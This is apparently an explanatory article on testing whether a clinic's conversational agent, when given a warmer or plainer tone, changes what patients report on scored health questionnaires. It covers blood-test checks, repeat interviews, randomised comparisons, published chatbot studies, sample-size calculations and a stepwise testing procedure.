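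A stricter version would let patients choose the tone for everything except the scored questionnaire. The agent could be as chatty as they liked when it booked appointments or sent reminders, but it would use the same neutral wording with everyone for the questions and the text around them. A friendly agent that turned flat just before the alcohol question might make a patient wary, so it should explain the change before the questionnaire starts: "I'll ask the next questions in the same words for everyone." An earlier friendly chat could still affect the patient's answers, so the clinic would have to test for measurement equivalence, meaning that patients with the same true state get the same score whichever tone they chose.

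## How can one test whether tone has distorted the data?

Suppose a clinic makes its agent warmer, and average reported drinking then falls from six drinks a week to five. Patients may be drinking less, or they may be admitting less because they want the agent's approval. The warmer agent may also have kept different patients in the conversation or recorded their answers differently. Transcripts can expose some recording mistakes, but the clinic needs evidence from outside the conversation or a comparison between agents to separate the other explanations.

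### Checking answers against records, blood tests and devices

The most direct check is to measure the same thing another way. A laboratory can test blood for phosphatidylethanol, which forms in the body when someone drinks alcohol and stays detectable for some weeks. Step counters record walking, and pharmacy records show whether a patient collected her tablets.

Blood tests, pharmacy records and medical records don't measure exactly what the agent asked about. A blood test can suggest that a patient who reports two drinks a week is a heavy drinker, but it can't show whether she had 12 drinks or 14 in the past seven days. Pharmacy records can show that a patient collected her tablets, but not whether she took them. A medical record is a poor check if it contains only what the patient told her doctor, because she may have given the doctor the same inaccurate answer.

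An imperfect check, such as a blood test for heavy drinking, can still show which of two tones gets more accurate answers. Suppose a clinic assigns patients at random to a plain or a warm agent, then looks only at those whose blood suggests heavy drinking. If 90% of them admit it to the plain agent and 70% to the warm one, the warm agent is getting more false answers. The clinic would have to blood-test a random sample of patients, because testing only those who reported heavy drinking would miss the ones who hid it.

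There is no blood test for pain or low mood, so researchers check whether patients' answers rise and fall with related measures. The US FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), guidance for companies running drug and device trials, gives the example of comparing patients' reports of how well their legs work with their walking speed and leg strength. The agency expects only a moderate correlation, because patients live in different surroundings. This check could miss a tone that lowered everybody's score by one point, since subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change a correlation.

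### Asking the same patients again

A second interview shows whether patients answer consistently. The FDA recommends an interval long enough for people to forget their first answers but short enough for their health to stay the same, which might mean a week or two.

People's answers vary somewhat even when the questionnaire stays the same. *PRO Data Collection in Clinical Trials Using Mixed Modes* (Eremenco, Coons and colleagues, 2014) describes a "double-cross" study, which allows for this by having people complete the original version, then the new one, then the original again. A clinic could do the same with a plain agent, then a warm one, then the plain one again. If answers differ no more between the two agents than between the two plain interviews, tone probably isn't adding much variation.

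A patient who has 14 drinks every week and always says "six" is consistent but inaccurate. Repeating the question can also hide an effect of tone. A patient who has told the plain agent "six" may tell the warm agent "six" to avoid contradicting herself, even if she would have said "ten" had she met the warm one first.

A clinic could split a questionnaire in two and have each patient complete one half in each tone. Marquardt, Graf and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split in a German rehabilitation clinic, in *Multimodal interactive assistance for inclusive collection of patient-reported outcome measures*. They divided 82 questions into two halves with similar but not identical items. Ninety patients completed one half with an encouraging speech assistant called Mia and the other half without her, in random order. Completing the questionnaire with Mia took more mental effort on average.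 The article doesn't analyse the health answers, so it doesn't show whether Mia changed them. The design also wouldn't work for a single question, such as the number of drinks, which can't be split.

### Assigning tones at random

The clinic could instead give each patient one tone, chosen at random, and compare the groups' average answers. With enough patients, the groups should drink about the same amount. A clear difference in the averages would mean that tone affected either what patients reported or which patients finished. Comparing the finishers' ages, diagnoses and earlier scores can help separate these two effects. But without an outside check, the clinic won't know which average is closer to the truth.

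Opposite effects on different patients can cancel out in an average, so the clinic should also compare how widely the answers vary and how many patients in each group pass the threshold for heavy drinking.

### Moving a questionnaire to a new format

Guidance on patient-reported outcome measures has dealt mainly with moving them from paper to screens and telephones. The aim is measurement equivalence between the old format and the new one. Eremenco and colleagues, a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, matched the evidence they wanted to the size of the change:

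| Change | Example | Recommended evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | "Circle" becomes "touch" | Interviews with 10 to 15 people about how they understand the questions, and a usability test |
| Moderate | Patients hear the questions instead of reading them | A study in which about 60 people complete both versions in random order, and a usability test |
| Substantial | The questions cover a different period | Full validation, as for a new questionnaire |

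They also warned against mixing formats within a trial, especially for the same patient, because a change of format can look like a change in health. Switching a patient from a brisk agent to a gentle one could cause the same problem.

Researchers have since become less worried about ordinary format changes. Muehlhausen, Doll and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence of electronic and paper administration of patient-reported outcome measures*, found 72 suitable studies from 2007 to 2013 alone. *Agreement Among Paper and Electronic Modes of the EQ-5D-5L* supports the equivalence of the paper, screen and automated telephone versions of a common quality-of-life questionnaire. O'Donohoe, Reasner and Kovacs (2023), in *Updated Recommendations on Evidence Needed to Support Measurement Comparability*, concluded that further testing is unnecessary if enough evidence already exists and developers follow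 good practice when transferring the questionnaire. The FDA's 2025 guidance takes a similar view of small and moderate changes. Mowlem and O'Donohoe (2026), in *Accessible data collection methods in clinical trials*, argue that fear of altering the measurements has kept electronic questionnaires too rigid for some patients with disabilities.

A clinic still needs to test a chatty agent, because most of this evidence comes from questionnaires that kept nearly the same wording in each format. A conversational agent may add sympathy, rephrase questions and turn free text into scores. If it changes "the past seven days" to "lately", the question covers a different period, and the FDA warns that such a change may in effect create a new measure. An agent that shows the original questions and answer options word for word is much closer to what these studies tested, although they didn't test the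 friendly remarks around the questions.

Two versions of an agent can also produce the same total score even when patients answer individual questions differently. To check for this, researchers compare patients who have the same overall level of, say, depression but used different agents. If those who used the warm agent consistently score lower on the self-harm question, its tone may have affected their answers. The FDA suggests this kind of analysis for comparing groups such as older and younger patients, and it could also work for comparing tones.

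### The same questions on paper, on the web and in a chat

Schick (2022), in *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, tested whether a chatbot gets the same answers as established formats. In a German laboratory, 146 young adults, mostly students with an average age of 24, answered questions about psychological distress and alcohol three times: on paper, on a web form and with a scripted chatbot. The order varied. The chatbot had a humanlike icon, could make simple small talk and showed moving dots while "typing". People could type their answers or press a button. These are the average scores, with the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

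| Questionnaire | Paper | Web form | Chatbot | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress in the past month (K10) | 19.36 | 19.77 | 19.70 | 0.96 |
| Distress in the past week (BSI-18) | 11.54 | 11.56 | 11.09 | 0.99 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT-3) | 3.42 | 3.40 | 3.43 | 1.00 |

To look for socially desirable responding, the researchers checked whether people's scores differed between formats. They found no significant difference, regardless of people's general tendency to describe themselves favourably or whether they had been told that the research team would review their answers immediately and might follow up. The chatbot created more social presence than the web form, but not much (2.74 against 1.48 out of 7).

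People had only about a minute between formats, so they could easily remember how much they had just said they drank. This may be why agreement on alcohol was almost perfect. Schick acknowledges that wanting to be consistent may have outweighed any wish to look good. When the researchers compared only the first format each person used, they again found no differences. But this left about 49 people per format, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 points in the alcohol score, which averaged only 3.4, so a smaller distortion could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also had only one chatbot, so it can't show whether a warmer one would have got different answers.

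*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) reports a similar comparison using a language model. HopeBot ran on GPT-4o and could speak as well as write. It built rapport for up to 20 turns before giving the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. The analysis covered 132 adults in the UK and China, all of whom had first completed the PHQ-9 on their own online. HopeBot's scores differed from the online form's by an average of 0.05 points, and the intraclass correlation was 0.91.

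Even so, 37 people (28%) fell into a different severity category. This barely changed the group totals, since 39 people scored at or above the usual cut-off of 10 on the form and 37 did with HopeBot. A health service estimating how common depression is could use either version, but the differences would matter more to a doctor deciding whether one patient needs treatment.

HopeBot may not have caused these changes. Some people would probably have changed category just by filling in the form again, but nobody was given it twice. A double-cross study would have shown how many. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled because their responses were incomplete or poor quality, so the results may not apply to less careful patients.

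### When the warm agent finds more cases

An agent can get more people to answer but a smaller share of them to answer truthfully. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, 300 of whom drink heavily. Heavy drinkers are as likely to finish as anybody else, and nobody falsely claims to drink heavily. With a plain agent, 60% of patients finish, and 90% of the heavy drinkers among them admit it. With a warm agent, 80% finish, but only 70% of the heavy drinkers among them admit it.

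| | Plain agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who finish | 600 | 800 |
| Heavy drinkers among them | 180 | 240 |
| Heavy drinkers who admit it | 162 | 168 |
| Heavy drinkers who deny it | 18 | 72 |
| Estimated share of heavy drinkers | 162 / 600 = 27% | 168 / 800 = 21% |

If the clinic wants to offer help to as many heavy drinkers as possible and can't do anything further, the warm agent is slightly better, because it finds six more. The plain agent is clearly better for estimating how common heavy drinking is, since the true figure is 30%.

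The plain agent is also safer if doctors will use the answers when prescribing drugs that interact badly with alcohol. Of the 438 patients it records as not drinking heavily, 18 (4%) actually do, compared with 72 of 632 (11%) for the warm agent. A false denial is worse than a missing answer here because it may stop the doctor from asking about drinking.

Following up the patients who didn't finish could reverse which agent finds more heavy drinkers. Suppose a nurse phones all of them, and half the heavy drinkers among them admit it. With the plain agent, 120 heavy drinkers didn't finish, so the nurse finds 60 more, for a total of 222. With the warm agent, 60 didn't finish, so she finds 30 more, for a total of 198. But she has to make 400 calls with the plain agent, compared with 200 with the warm one.

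A clinic tracking a trend may only need the error to stay the same. If the true share of heavy drinkers fell from 30% to 20%, the warm agent's estimate would fall from 21% to 14%, still a drop of a third. But switching from the plain agent to the warm one would lower the clinic's estimate from 27% to 21% even if nobody drank less.

A real clinic would see only the completion rates and how many patients admitted heavy drinking. It would need an outside check, such as a blood test, to count the false denials.

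### How many patients a test needs

Small tests can easily miss differences that matter. In the experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues, students reported 1.5 fewer drinks a week to responsive chatbots than to generic ones. Suppose a clinic wants to detect a difference that large between two tones, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 6.5 drinks. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

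n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

n = 2 × 7.84 × (6.5 / 1.5)² ≈ 295

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The clinic therefore needs about 295 answers per group, or 590 in all. If only 60% of patients finish with one of the agents, the clinic has to assign about 490 patients to each group. It would need four times as many answers to detect a difference half as large. Schuetzler and colleagues had about 57 people per group for this comparison, and with that many the clinic would have less than a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 drinks.

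Giving every patient both tones would take far fewer people. If patients' two answers had a correlation of 0.9, about 30 patients would be enough. But the correlation might be that high only because patients remembered what they had said the first time.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two tones are equivalent. The clinic should decide beforehand how large a difference it can accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably consistent with the data, falls within that limit. With 295 patients per group, the 95% interval extends about 1.05 drinks either side of the observed difference. Suppose the limit is 1.5 drinks in either direction:

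- If the observed difference is 0.3 drinks, the interval runs from −0.75 to 1.35. The clinic can treat the tones as equivalent for average reported drinking.
- If it is 0.8 drinks, the interval runs from −0.25 to 1.85. The difference isn't significant, but it could still be larger than the clinic can accept.

### Testing an agent in use

A clinic that already uses an agent could test it like this:

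1. Fix the wording of the scored questions. Ordinary software, not the language model, should insert each question and its answer options exactly as they appear in the validated form. The clinic should also check transcripts for remarks by the model that hint at an answer.

2. Read the answers back to the patient. Eremenco and colleagues recommend that automated phone systems confirm two-digit answers, because the system may record a "10" as "1". An agent that interprets free text needs this even more. It should show the patient's own words beside the recorded answer and ask her to enter the right number, since some people will simply agree if it asks, "Is that right?" It should do this for every answer, including those that the model marks green for high confidence. Reading back won't reveal that a patient chose to say "six" instead of "fourteen".

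3. Keep recordings of spoken answers, if patients consent. Tirumala and colleagues cite an average error rate of about 11% of words for live speech recognition and suggest correcting mistakes by processing the audio again afterwards. They also note that people may round numbers more when they speak, so the clinic shouldn't pool spoken and typed answers without comparing them first.

4. Pin the model to one dated version, and store that version, the system prompt and the tone setting with every answer. Marquardt and colleagues kept developing their assistant during their trial, in three cycles, so their results don't describe a single fixed system. A clinic that did the same without keeping a log couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from its patients or its software.

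5. Randomly assign patients to the agent or the validated form, using the sample size calculation above. Compare completion rates, average scores, the spread of scores and answers to individual questions. Where an outside measure exists, use it on a random sample from both groups.

6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the voice or the tone. The clinic can start with scripted patients whose correct answers it knows, such as one who says "two a night, every night" and should end up with 14 drinks in the record. This takes little time and can catch recording errors before the new version reaches anybody. Scripted patients have nothing to hide, though, so the clinic must then randomly assign real patients to the old and new versions to find out whether the change has made them more or less candid. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the clinic can compare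 the new version with the validated form instead.
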